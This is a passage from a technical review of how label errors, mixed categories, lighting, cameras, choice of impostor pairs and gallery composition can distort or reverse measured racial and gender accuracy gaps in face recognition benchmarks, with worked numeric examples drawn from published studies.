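A ranking can also reverse with only two groups if the mislabelled people are the ones the matcher fails on. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 40 failures in A (4%) and 30 in B (3%). If 20 of A's failures carry the label B, the measured rates are 20/980 = 2.0% for A and 50/1,020 = 4.9% for B, though only 1% of the 2,000 people have the wrong label. If those 20 people had been a random sample of A, about one would have been a failure, and the measured rates would have stayed close to 4% and 3%. Six mislabelled failures would be enough to reverse the ranking.

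Labeling errors and matching errors could plausibly be linked when a classifier assigns race from the same photographs that the matcher compares, since bad lighting could mislead both. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) looked for such a link using gender in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* They ran three gender classifiers and two matchers, without retraining the matchers, on about 127,000 mugshots from MORPH 3, a version of the MORPH dataset. People with at least one misclassified photograph had lower genuine scores, on average, than people with none. This held for both matchers, all three classifiers, and African-American and Caucasian men and women.

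The differences were small, ranging from 0.008 to 0.038 in cosine similarity with the ArcFace matcher and Microsoft's classifier. But a photograph given the wrong gender was slightly less likely to be part of a false match. The study didn't test race labels, so it gives a reason to check for a link but no estimate of its size. Labels from police records or self-declaration are less exposed to the problem because they don't depend on the test photograph.

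Wrong labels can exaggerate a gap too. In a lending example from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), testers infer applicants' race from where they live. They count members of the disadvantaged group who live in rich neighbourhoods, where applicants tend to get loans, as advantaged, and members of the advantaged group who live in poor neighbourhoods, where applicants tend to be refused, as disadvantaged. Both mistakes widen the measured gap. A race classifier would also widen it if it labelled underexposed photographs of lighter-skinned people as Black, because underexposed photographs tend to produce more false non-matches.

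### False matches between people with the same label

A false non-match involves one person, so a wrong label just moves the error to another group. A false match involves two people, and testers often pair people only with others who have the same race label. A mislabeled person then forms cross-race pairs in a set meant to contain one race.

If a share p of the people labelled A truly belong there, two people drawn at random from that set both belong to A with probability p² and both to B with probability (1 − p)². The remaining pairs have one person from each group:

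FMR = p²·f_A + (1 − p)²·f_B + 2p(1 − p)·f_AB

Here f_A and f_B are the false match rates within each group, and f_AB is the rate for cross-race pairs. When p is 0.9, the three weights are 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18, so 19% of pairs contain at least one wrong label even though only 10% of labels are wrong.

The effect of wrong labels on the measured gap depends on f_AB, the false match rate for pairs of people from different groups, which is usually far lower than the rates within groups. When Grother and colleagues tested Imperial-002 on men aged 35 to 50, pairs of one Indian and one Chinese man had about 3.5 false matches per million, compared with about 260 for pairs of Indian men and 1,000 for pairs of Chinese men.

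Other matchers follow the same pattern. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial matchers, as supplied, on images of 333 volunteers who had reported their own race. All five gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people of the same race and gender than to pairs who differed in both. An iris recognition algorithm did not show this effect.

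Suppose 10% of the men labelled Chinese are Indian, and 10% of those labelled Indian are Chinese. Per million pairs, the measured false matches are:

labelled Chinese: 0.81 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 260 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 813

labelled Indian: 0.81 × 260 + 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 221

The labelling mistakes make both groups appear to have fewer false matches than they really do. With false non-matches, the same mistakes would make one group look better and the other worse. A simple weighted average, which would give 926 for the men labelled Chinese, would be right only if cross-race pairs matched at a rate halfway between the two groups' own rates.

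Impurity lowers the FMR, so the rule about p + q does not guarantee the correct ranking here. Suppose group A has 130 false matches per million pairs, group B has 100, and cross-race pairs never match. If 80% of the people labeled A belong to A, the rest belong to B, and B's label is perfect, the measured rate for A is 0.64 × 130 + 0.04 × 100 ≈ 87. A then appears to have a lower rate than B, even with only two groups and random label errors.

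Large gaps are much harder to reverse. If A's true FMR were ten times B's and B's label were perfect, A would appear to do better only if its label were less than 18% pure. Random label errors are therefore unlikely to explain the tenfold and hundredfold gaps in the NIST study.

The assumption of a low f_AB can fail for closely related populations. In the same test of Imperial-002, pairs of Ghanaian men had about 620 false matches per million, pairs of Haitian men about 230, and mixed pairs about 210. A tester who cannot measure f_AB should try both a very low value and one close to the within-group rates.

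### Broad categories are mixtures too

The same formula applies when every label is correct but two datasets define a category differently. "Asian" might cover mostly Chinese people in one dataset and mostly Indian people in another. The table uses the Imperial-002 rates to show what a tester would measure for a group that mixes the two populations.

| Make-up of the "Asian" group | False matches per million pairs |
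|---|---|
| All Chinese | 1,000 |
| 90% Chinese, 10% Indian | 813 |
| Half Chinese, half Indian | 317 |
| 10% Chinese, 90% Indian | 221 |
| All Indian | 260 |

Nigerian men had 470. An "Asian" group that is 90% Chinese would therefore rank worse than the Nigerian group, and one that is half Chinese would rank better, even with the same matcher and no labelling mistakes. A mixed group can have a lower FMR than either population alone, as in the fourth row, because so many of its pairs are between the two populations.

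NIST's demographics page reports East Asia and South Asia separately, so it doesn't mix those two groups. But it pairs people born anywhere in the same region, and each region also mixes populations. Grother and colleagues' East Asian region included both China and the Philippines. With the Imperial-002 algorithm, pairs of one Chinese and one Filipino man had about 245 false matches per million, against 1,000 for pairs of Chinese men and 1,300 for pairs of Filipino men. Pairs drawn at random from an even mix of the two would therefore have about 700.

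Error rates differ between finer groups in other tests too. With one system in Geradts's study, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean synthetic faces on video had false match rates 2 to 2.5 times the average for all groups. If the same is true of real faces, a dataset's result could depend on whether its Asian category includes Indonesians.

The FNMR of a mixed group is the average of its populations' FNMRs, weighted by the number of genuine pairs from each. This average always lies between the lowest and highest of those rates, but a change in the mix can move it past another group's rate.

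### How race classifiers affect the measured gap

Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, studied what happens when testers use a classifier to assign race labels. They derived a mixture formula for any number of groups:

measured error for label g = Σ (π_a · c_ag · e_a) ÷ Σ (π_a · c_ag)

The sums run over all true groups a. π_a is group a's share of the dataset, c_ag is the share of group a that the classifier labels g, and e_a is group a's true error rate. The c values form the classifier's confusion matrix.

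From this they derived a limit on how far the measured rate can be from the true one. The limit is the largest difference between group g's true error rate and any other group's, multiplied by the ratio of wrong to right labels among the people labelled g. In the three-group example above, the limit for A is 3 points × 0.4/0.6 = 2 points, and the actual distance is 1.2 points. The limit approaches zero as the classifier improves.

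They also showed that testers who know the confusion matrix can work backwards from the measured rates to the true ones. However, the corrected rates would vary more from one sample to another. The more often the classifier confuses groups, the larger this increase in variance can be.

Both results assume that label errors are unrelated to recognition errors within each true group. The theory also assumes that both people in an impostor pair belong to the same group, so it doesn't cover the cross-race pairs that wrong labels create.

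Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues built new race classifiers. They took networks already trained for face recognition, left them unchanged, and trained a small classifier on top of each with 100,000 photographs from BUPT. They compared these classifiers with the FairFace classifier and with DeepFace, an open-source toolkit. The table shows one of their best classifiers, which used the IR50 network.

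| Race classifier | Accuracy on BFW | Accuracy on RFW | Accuracy on BUPT | Inconsistency on BFW | Inconsistency on BUPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 87.9% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| DeepFace | 82.3% | 82.3% | 74.4% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| New classifier (IR50) | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The inconsistency score, which they call homogeneity entropy, measures whether a classifier gives the same label to different photographs of one person. For each person, it is:

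−Σ (s_k · log s_k) ÷ log(number of categories)

Here s_k is the share of the person's photographs with label k. The score is 0 if all the photographs have the same label and 1 if they are spread evenly over every category. If a classifier with four categories labels 20 of a person's photographs Indian and the other 5 Asian, that person's score is 0.36. The figures in the table are averages over everyone in the dataset.

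A tester can calculate this consistency score without knowing anyone's race, which makes it useful for a new dataset. It can reveal a bad classifier, but even a perfect score doesn't show that a classifier is good, because one that labelled every face White would also score perfectly.

If the four groups are equally large and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other three, labels from a classifier with accuracy r multiply every measured difference in FNMR by r − (1 − r)/3. On RFW, FairFace's labels would shrink the differences by about 16%, and the new classifier's more accurate labels would shrink them by about 6%. Real errors are less evenly spread, so some gaps would shrink more than others, and rankings could change.

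Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues did not run a matcher with each set of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much any real recognition gap would change. They also treated the datasets' own labels as correct, although software helped assign the labels in BFW and RFW. The new classifier beat FairFace by the widest margin on BUPT, the source of the new classifier's training labels, so part of that margin may come from learning BUPT's labelling rules.

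### What corrections can recover

The most dependable correction is to relabel some of the people by a better method, such as asking them. It is usually better to choose people with recognition errors than a random sample, because most people in a random sample will have none. In the earlier example with 70 failures among 2,000 people, a random tenth would include about seven failures, while checking all 70 would reveal the 20 wrong labels and recover the true rates of 4% and 3%. If some of the successes had wrong labels too, the tester would also have to relabel a sample of them to correct the group sizes. For false matches, the tester would check the labels of both people in each pair. Relabelling fails if the new annotators judge from the same poor photographs and repeat the mistakes.

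Some testers estimate label errors from a different dataset. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) uses a separate dataset in which people's race is known to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of people with a given label who don't belong to that group (1 − p in the notation above). The estimate is reliable only if the two datasets have a similar mix of groups, since the same annotator's labels for a group can be 90% correct in one dataset and 50% correct in another.

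With two groups, inverting the confusion matrix amounts to dividing the measured gap in FNMR by p + q − 1. In the opening example, dividing the measured gap of 2.1 points by 0.7 gives the true gap of 3 points. The division also enlarges any sampling error, by a factor of 1.4 in this case and by 5 if p + q − 1 is 0.2. If p + q is 1, the gap cannot be corrected.

Inversion can increase the error in the measured gap when label errors are related to recognition errors. In the example with 20 mislabelled failures, A appears to do better than B by 2.86 points. The labels are 100% and 98% pure, so inversion changes the gap to 2.92 points, still in the wrong direction.

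For false matches, a tester has to invert the pair formula instead, which requires measuring three rates, one within each of the two labels and one for pairs with different labels. A tester who discarded the cross-label pairs would have to guess f_AB.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes another approach, a weighted estimator that uses the classifier's probabilities rather than its final labels. It counts a person with a 90% probability of belonging to A as 0.9 of a person in A and 0.1 in B. Weighting can shrink the measured gap further, even though it seems to account for uncertainty. Suppose A and B are equally large, with true error rates of 4% and 1%, and the classifier is 90% sure of every label and right 90% of the time. The true gap is 3 points. Ordinary labels give a gap of 2.4 points, and weighting gives 1.92 because it mixes the groups again after the wrong labels have already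 mixed them.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that the weighted estimate is necessarily biased if outcomes still differ by race among people with the same observed characteristics. In face recognition, this would happen if a matcher had different error rates for Black and white people to whom the classifier assigns the same race probabilities. A tester looking for racial gaps can hardly assume that those error rates are equal.

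When testers cannot calculate the exact gap, they can still report a range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses the weighted estimate as a lower bound and a straight-line fit of errors against probabilities as an upper bound. In the last example, the range is 1.92 to 3 points, and the true gap is at its upper end. The bounds hold only if errors, true group and probability are related in certain ways, and testers need some true labels to check this.

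A range calculated without such assumptions can be too wide to show which group has the higher failure rate. Suppose the tester who measured 20 failures in A and 50 in B knows that 20 people labelled B belong to A, but not which ones. If none of those 20 are among the failures, the true rates are 2% for A and 5% for B. If all of them are, the rates are 4% for A and 3% for B. The tester can't tell which group does worse without finding those 20 people.

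These methods mostly come from work on decisions about one person at a time. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) uses loan approvals as its running example. The methods carry over more easily to false non-matches than to false matches, because each false match involves two people and two labels.

Statistical correction cannot recover separate error rates for subgroups that a dataset does not label. If a dataset records only "Asian", for example, researchers cannot use its overall error rate for that category to calculate separate rates for Chinese and Indian people.

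## Differences in photographs, comparisons and galleries

Two datasets can produce different accuracy rankings of racial groups even if all their race labels are correct. The photographs may differ in lighting, pose or sharpness, and testers may pair the faces differently or search them against different galleries.

### Two datasets from one collection

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, compared BFW with BA-test, their own "bias-aware" dataset. Both datasets come from VGGFace2, so their photographs share a style.

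BFW has equal numbers of people and images in eight groups (four races, each split by sex), but its images vary freely in pose, brightness and quality. BA-test has very unequal numbers, from 3,631 White men down to 188 Black women, but much more uniform photographs. Wu and Bowyer removed blurred and low-quality images, faces turned more than 20 degrees from the camera, and faces that were too dark or too bright. They also removed many photographs labeled as the wrong person in VGGFace2. This left 177,227 of about 3.3 million images.

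In each dataset, they set the threshold so that White men had an FMR of 1 in 10,000, then measured the other groups' FMRs at that threshold. They did the same with a random sample of VGGFace2 that had as many people and images as BA-test but none of its image controls. The table gives each group's FMR as a multiple of the rate for White men.

| | BFW | Random VGGFace2 sample | BA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
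| Asian women | 53.3 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| Black women | 35.7 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| Indian women | 33.4 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Indian men | 32.3 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Asian men | 22.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Black men | 16.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| White women | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Multiples are safer to use than the published rates because the paper lists White men's FMR as 0.001, which doesn't match one in 10,000 as either a proportion (0.0001) or a percentage (0.01). If only that figure is a misprint, the multiples are wrong too, but the order of the other seven groups stays the same.

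Asian women have the highest FMR in BFW (0.0533 in the paper's units). In BA-test, Black women have the highest (0.0302), and the rate for Asian women is about half that (0.0160). Wu and Bowyer's image controls don't explain the new ranking, because the groups are in the same order in the random sample, which had no controls, as in BA-test. The controls did lower every multiple, and Asian women's the most.

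The cause must therefore be another difference between BFW and the random sample, such as which people BFW includes or how they got their race labels. A single filing error could also matter. BFW's 100 Asian women form 4,950 pairs of people, so if one woman appeared under two names, pairs of her own photographs would make up 0.02% of the group's impostor pairs. The matcher would correctly match most of these, but they would count as false matches. This would add as many as 2 false matches per 10,000 pairs, twice the rate for White men at the same threshold. Among BA-test's 277 Asian women, the same error would add about a quarter of a false match per 10,000 pairs.

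Wu and Bowyer also tested whether equal numbers make a dataset fairer. For each group, they drew random samples of 200 people with 15 images each, 100 people with 20, and 50 people with 25. The distributions of genuine and impostor scores hardly changed. Adding people makes the estimates more precise without raising or lowering them. Balanced numbers therefore have little effect on a verification test that compares people within their own group, but they matter if the tester sets one threshold using pairs pooled from all groups.

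A different group stands out for false non-matches. Wu and Bowyer used 90 people from each group in BA-test, with five of the poorer photographs of each person. They ran five pretrained matchers, each with one threshold for everyone, set for an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. The table shows FNMRs converted from the true positive rates they report.

| Matcher, network and training data | Asian women | Black women | White men |
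|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace, ResNet-50, MS1MV2 | 35.0% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| MagFace, ResNet-100, MS1MV2 | 18.4% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100, MS1MV2 | 18.4% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-50, Glint360K | 18.8% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100, Glint360K | 10.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Asian women had the highest FNMR of all eight groups with every matcher. White men had the lowest with four of the five matchers, and Indian men had the lowest with the fifth. Even with BA-test's careful controls, the worst-off group was Black women by FMR but Asian women by FNMR.

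Controlling for one more feature can narrow the gap between men and women in one racial group and widen it in another. Men's photographs usually show more of the face than women's, partly because of hairstyles. When Wu and Bowyer used only pairs with similar visible face areas, the difference between men's and women's genuine scores shrank by 45% among Asian people but grew slightly among Indian people. The difference in impostor scores shrank by 27% among Black people and more than doubled among Indian people.

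### Lighting

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 MORPH mugshots. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the average was 139 for African-American men, 144 for African-American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. MORPH's photographers used fairly consistent indoor lighting, so underexposed faces were mostly African-American and overexposed faces were mostly Caucasian.

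The researchers then sorted impostor pairs by the brightness of both images and ran two matchers without retraining them. They set the threshold so that Caucasian men had an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The table shows false matches per million pairs with ArcFace. "Both extreme" means two very bright images for Caucasian people and two very dark ones for African-American people.

| | Both medium | Both extreme | One dark, one bright |
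|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 96 | 255 | 52 |
| African-American men | 374 | 462 | 168 |
| Caucasian women | 359 | 1,014 | 166 |
| African-American women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 1,362 |

(The figure of 166 rests on only about 23 false matches.)

Very dark and very bright images lose facial detail, so two strangers look more alike. If one image is dark and the other bright, strangers look less alike and false matches become rarer. But similarity scores for two images of the same person fall even further, so the matcher wrongly rejects more people.

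Lighting could reverse a ranking. When all the images have medium brightness, Caucasian men have about a quarter as many false matches as African-American men. But at the rates above, Caucasian men would have more (255 against 168) in a dataset where all their photographs were very bright and each pair of African-American men had one dark image and one bright. Such a dataset would be unusual, and lighting explains only part of the gap on MORPH. With medium brightness throughout, African-American women still had 34 times as many false matches as Caucasian men.

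Brightness affected the commercial matcher, COTS-D, in much the same way, but COTS-D had more false matches for Caucasians than for African Americans. In pairs of medium brightness, it had 34 false matches per million for African-American men and 96 for Caucasian men, and 263 for African-American women and 528 for Caucasian women. This is an exception to the pattern of white faces having the fewest false matches, which ArcFace follows on the same mugshots.

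Skin tone and brightness are easy to confuse, because a camera records both as lighter or darker pixels. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), Krishnapriya and colleagues tried to isolate skin tone. They looked only at African-American men in MORPH and compared two sets of impostor pairs, one with scores high enough to cause false matches and one with ordinary scores. Three people rated the skin tone in each image on a six-step scale. If darker skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more dark-skinned men, but the ratings were nearly the same in both sets. The result held for two matchers, and also after the researchers corrected the colours using the grey background. Automated ratings of one person's 150 photographs fell mostly in the three lightest steps before that correction and mostly in steps three to five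 after it.

For genuine pairs, the evidence that lighting matters is stronger. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, ran a fixed matcher on MORPH photographs of women. Caucasian women had lower genuine scores than African-American women, which fits the higher FNMRs that Krishnapriya and colleagues found for Caucasian people. Pangelinan and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups' score distributions, then chose pairs so that lighting was more alike in both groups:

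| How they chose the pairs | Pairs per group | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal brightness difference within pairs | 10,000 | 24% |
| The same, keeping only the smallest differences | 1,000 | 47% |
| Pairs in which both photographs had a varied range of brightness | 3,000 | 58% |
| Caucasian and African-American pairs with similar brightness patterns | 1,000 to 4,000 | 27% to 33% |

The 58% figure is probably too favorable, because the researchers chose those kinds of photographs after seeing that they had smaller gaps. But Caucasian women's scores rose more than African-American women's under every method, which suggests that the lighting had harmed Caucasian women's photographs more. Many of their photographs were overexposed. In 40% of the Caucasian photographs whose brightness had a single peak, at least a quarter of the face was nearly white.

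Lighting may therefore help explain why FNMR rankings reversed between NIST's mugshots and border photos. If bright light washed out pale faces in the mugshots, that would have contributed to the reversal, along with the underexposure of dark faces at the border.

### Cameras

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports a US Department of Homeland Security test of how much the camera matters. Eleven commercial camera systems photographed a pool of 363 volunteers in a controlled setting, and one commercial matcher compared the images with earlier photographs of the same people. Because the matcher stayed the same, differences in results between the systems came from how they took the pictures.

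People with darker skin had lower genuine scores on average, but the size of the effect varied from camera to camera and was almost negligible for the most accurate system. A vendor could therefore report a racial gap or almost none for the same matcher, depending on the camera. However, the test did not measure false non-matches.

Measured skin reflectance also predicted the scores better than self-identified race. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended this work to 148 combinations of camera and matcher, with 422 volunteers in one year and 560 in the next. For each combination, they looked for the smallest set of personal characteristics that explained the genuine scores well. Face lightness was in 61% of these sets and race in only 6%, always alongside lightness. Sirotin (2022) later reported a skin tone effect in 85 of 158 combinations.

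The time between photographs also mattered. Sirotin and Vemury found higher genuine scores for men than for women in 46% of the models they fitted to comparisons with photographs from earlier days, and less than half as often when the reference photographs were from the same day. A dataset whose photographs of each person come from one session could therefore hide a gap that appears over months or years. Groups may also differ in how long ago their reference photographs were taken.

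A camera system can also fail before a face image reaches the matcher. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), Cook, Cuffney and colleagues had 624 volunteers test two kiosks that were already in limited use. One kiosk failed to obtain a usable image for 0.32% of the volunteers, and the other failed for 7.05%. The second kiosk used a face detector from OpenCV, a popular free software library.

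The researchers ran OpenCV's detector on photographs from the better kiosk to find out whether the detector was to blame. It missed 8.36% of the faces. With other characteristics held constant, their statistical model estimated a failure rate of 0.28% for the volunteers with the lightest skin and 24.34% for those with the darkest. On carefully posed enrolment photographs of the same volunteers, the detector missed only 0.32% of faces, too few to show any gap. A newer neural-network detector missed no faces in either set.

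If a tester had used only the enrolment photographs, the old detector would have seemed reliable for everyone. Benchmarks often supply images already cropped to the face, and such images cannot reveal detection failures. Some detection gaps involve traits other than skin. With Dlib, another free library, height mattered most, and the predicted failure rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest volunteers to 22.80% for the tallest.

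### Which strangers to compare

Testers often form impostor pairs by comparing everyone with everyone else. Many of those pairs differ in race or sex, which makes them easy to tell apart. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured how much these easy pairs inflate the accuracy of four fixed algorithms on the GBU challenge images. Accuracy fell when they allowed only impostor pairs of the same race, and fell further when the pairs also had to be of the same sex. The two older algorithms lost the most accuracy.

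Unrestricted pairing can also reverse a ranking. Take Imperial-002's false matches per million pairs again: 1,000 for Chinese men, 260 for Indian men and 3.5 for mixed pairs. Suppose a dataset is one-tenth Chinese and nine-tenths Indian, and a tester compares each man with all the others:

Chinese men: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 103 per million

Indian men: 0.9 × 260 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 234 per million

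Indian men now appear to have more than twice as many false matches as Chinese men, even though their false match rate within their own group is only about a quarter of the Chinese men's. This happens because most of the Chinese men's comparisons are with Indian men, and the matcher almost never mistakes a Chinese man for an Indian man. If the groups were the same size, Chinese men would correctly show the higher rate here. Comparing men only within their own group would give both the correct order and the correct rates.

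The ages of the people in the pairs can matter too. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* cites a 2019 study by Howard and colleagues in which African-American men had a higher FMR than Caucasian men among those under 40, but a lower FMR among those 40 and over. Two datasets with the same racial mix but different ages could therefore differ in which race has more false matches.

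### Choosing hard pairs

Modern matchers make so few mistakes on ordinary photographs that benchmark builders often select difficult ones. The GBU challenge has three sets of image pairs, called Good, Bad and Ugly. Its builders sorted the pairs by the scores of three leading algorithms from a 2006 competition.

Cavazos and colleagues compared accuracy on Asian and Caucasian faces in each set, using a separate threshold for each race so that both had the same very low FMR. The two newest algorithms had almost no gap on the Good and Bad sets. On the Ugly set, both were more accurate on Caucasian faces, so a tester who used only the easier sets would have missed the difference. One of these algorithms, A2019, had a slightly higher AUC for Asian faces over all the photographs but was more accurate on Caucasian faces at strict thresholds.

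The oldest algorithm, A2011, had the opposite pattern, with a small gap on the Good set but no advantage for Caucasian faces on the Ugly set. A2011 combines the three algorithms that sorted the pairs. The Ugly set therefore contains pairs on which A2011 was bound to do badly whatever the person's race, and this may have hidden its gap.

The difficulty of a pair depends partly on the matcher. Wang and colleagues list results on GBU at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The combined algorithm used to choose the pairs accepted 98% of genuine pairs in the Good set and only 15% in the Ugly set, while an ArcFace matcher accepted 96% and 75%, respectively.

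Wang and colleagues took the idea for RFW from the Ugly set. Each of RFW's four groups has about 14,000 possible genuine pairs and 50 million impostor pairs. For the usual accuracy test, they used cosine similarity to select 6,000 difficult pairs per group, half of them genuine pairs that a model scored as unlike and half impostor pairs that it scored as alike.

Testing only the highest-scoring impostor pairs can inflate the difference between two groups' false match rates (FMRs) and understate their ratio. Suppose each group has 50 million impostor pairs, and a matcher wrongly matches 500 of group A's and 3,000 of group B's. The FMRs are 0.001% and 0.006%. If a tester keeps only the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs from each group, the FMRs at the same threshold become 17% and 100%. The ratio is still six, but the difference has grown from 0.005 to 83 percentage points. If the matcher had wrongly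 matched 6,000 of group B's pairs, the ratio across all pairs would be 12, but group B's FMR on the selected pairs would still be 100% and the ratio there would still be six.

The measured gap also depends on the rule for selecting impostor pairs. If the tester instead kept pairs from one narrow range of scores in both groups, all of them would fall on the same side of the threshold. The matcher used to select the pairs would then appear to have no gap, though another matcher might still have one.

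Wang and colleagues tested four commercial services and four research models on RFW's difficult pairs, without adapting them to the dataset:

| Accuracy (%) | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 87.6 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 75.8 |
| Face++ | 93.9 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| Baidu | 89.1 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 78.0 |
| Amazon | 90.5 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Center loss | 87.2 | 81.9 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
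| SphereFace | 90.8 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| ArcFace | 92.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| VGGFace2 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 83.4 |

Six of the eight systems were least accurate on African faces, and the other two on Asian faces. All but Baidu's service, which did best on Asian faces, were most accurate on Caucasian faces. Selecting hard pairs probably didn't create the Caucasian advantage, because Wang and colleagues describe the same broad order when they also tested the research models on all possible pairs. But the selection makes the size of these gaps a poor guide to ordinary use. It may also have contributed to the contrast that Öztürk and colleagues found between RFW and IJB-C, since their IJB-C comparisons weren't selected for difficulty.

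### When scores define difficulty

UFPR-PEs, the dataset of Brazilian politicians, shows how this kind of selection can complicate a result. Diano and colleagues tested one pretrained ArcFace model on 547,519 video frames, searching each against a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. They grouped the frames by cosine similarity to the politician's own portrait and reported rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches that ranked the right person first.

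| Difficulty | Similarity to own portrait | Frames | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | Between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% |

Accuracy was close to perfect for every race or colour category on easy and medium frames, but gaps appeared on hard frames. In closed-set identification, where everyone in the search images is in the gallery, accuracy was highest for white politicians, lower and similar for Black and *parda* politicians, and lowest for yellow and indigenous politicians.

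Part of this result is circular. A frame counts as easy because a matcher gives it a high similarity score with the correct portrait, and few wrong portraits will score higher. High accuracy on easy frames is therefore almost guaranteed for every group. In verification, the hard frames had an AUC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing, but the definition of a hard frame capped genuine scores at 0.30 without capping impostor scores.

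Dividing frames this way can even hide a gap. Suppose 2% of group A's frames and 10% of group B's are hard, and for both groups the matcher is 20% accurate on hard frames and 99.9% accurate on the rest. There is no gap at either level of difficulty, but overall accuracy is 98.3% for A and 91.9% for B. A tester needs to know what share of each group's frames are hard as well as how accurate the matcher is on them. Measuring difficulty without a matcher, such as by resolution or head angle, would avoid the circularity.

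The ranking also changed with the task. In open-set identification, the indigenous group had the highest rank-1 accuracy and the yellow group had the lowest. The indigenous group had been among the lowest in the closed-set test. Both tests used the same model, so a claim that it works badly for indigenous people would need to specify the kind of search.

Small numbers may have contributed to that reversal. Indigenous people are 0.6% of Brazil's population, and the same share of the 5,103 politicians in the videos would be about 30 people. Each politician averages about 107 frames, so a few people with poor videos could account for most of a small group's hard frames. Diano and colleagues also warn that faces their detector missed never entered the dataset. They expect those faces to be among the most degraded, which would make the real gaps larger than the measured ones.

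### Who is in the gallery

Group sizes matter much more in identification than in verification. Someone who isn't in the gallery can still cause a false match with anyone who is, and is most likely to match a person of the same race and sex. The more such people the gallery contains, the higher the risk. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call this the watchlist imbalance effect. For a gallery with two groups, they estimate the chance that a search for someone from group x returns at least one false match as:

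P(x) = 1 − (1 − f_x)^N_x × (1 − f_xy)^N_y

Here f_x is the FMR within group x, f_xy is the FMR between the groups, and N_x and N_y are the numbers of people enrolled from each group. The formula treats a search as a series of independent comparisons.

A gallery of the people in Krishnapriya and colleagues' copy of MORPH would hold 10,350 African-Americans and 2,769 Caucasians. If a matcher made 1 false match per 100,000 comparisons within either group and none between them, an African-American person outside the gallery would have a 9.8% chance of a false match (1 − 0.99999^10,350), and a Caucasian person would have a 2.7% chance (1 − 0.99999^2,769).

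| People in the gallery | African-American person outside it | Caucasian person outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,350 African-American, 2,769 Caucasian | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| 2,769 African-American, 10,350 Caucasian | 2.7% | 9.8% |

Reversing the gallery's composition reverses the ranking, even though the matcher performs equally well on both groups in verification. False matches between groups would reduce the effect. With 1 such match per million comparisons, the figures in the first row become 10.1% and 3.7%.

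When the chances of a false match are small and false matches between groups are rare, each group's risk is roughly its FMR multiplied by its number of people in the gallery. The first gallery has 3.7 times as many African-American as Caucasian people, so Caucasian people would face the greater risk only if their FMR were more than 3.7 times that of African-American people.

Drozdowski and colleagues tested the effect on men and women, using about 13,000 people from MORPH and a pretrained ArcFace matcher. In verification, women had almost four times as many false matches as men. With equal numbers of men and women in the gallery, women also had the higher risk in identification. When men made up 75% of the gallery, the risks were nearly the same. When men made up 90%, they had the higher risk, as the rule predicts, because nine men for every woman more than outweighed a fourfold difference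 in FMR. The full formula somewhat overestimated the risks but closely predicted the ratios between them.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a most-wanted list made up mostly of men. Men who are not on the list are more likely than women to match someone who is, because they share male facial features with more of the people on it. The same reasoning applies to a mugshot database in which one race is overrepresented. A verification benchmark cannot reveal this risk, because it contains no gallery.

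The gallery also affects searches for people who are enrolled. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained new models on photographs of celebrities while varying the shares of men and women, then tested them by closed-set identification. With a balanced gallery, the models were equally accurate on men and women only when about 90% of the people in the training data were women.

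Developers often split one collection at random into training and test photographs, so both parts have the same imbalance. Cherepanova and colleagues found that the effects of the two imbalances can partly cancel out, so that the test underestimates the model's bias. Training on more men improves accuracy on men, but a test gallery with more men also contains more similar faces that the model can confuse with the right one. If the developer then uses the model with a balanced gallery, men no longer have that disadvantage, and the gap can be wider than the test suggested.

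## Checking whether a change in ranking exceeds chance

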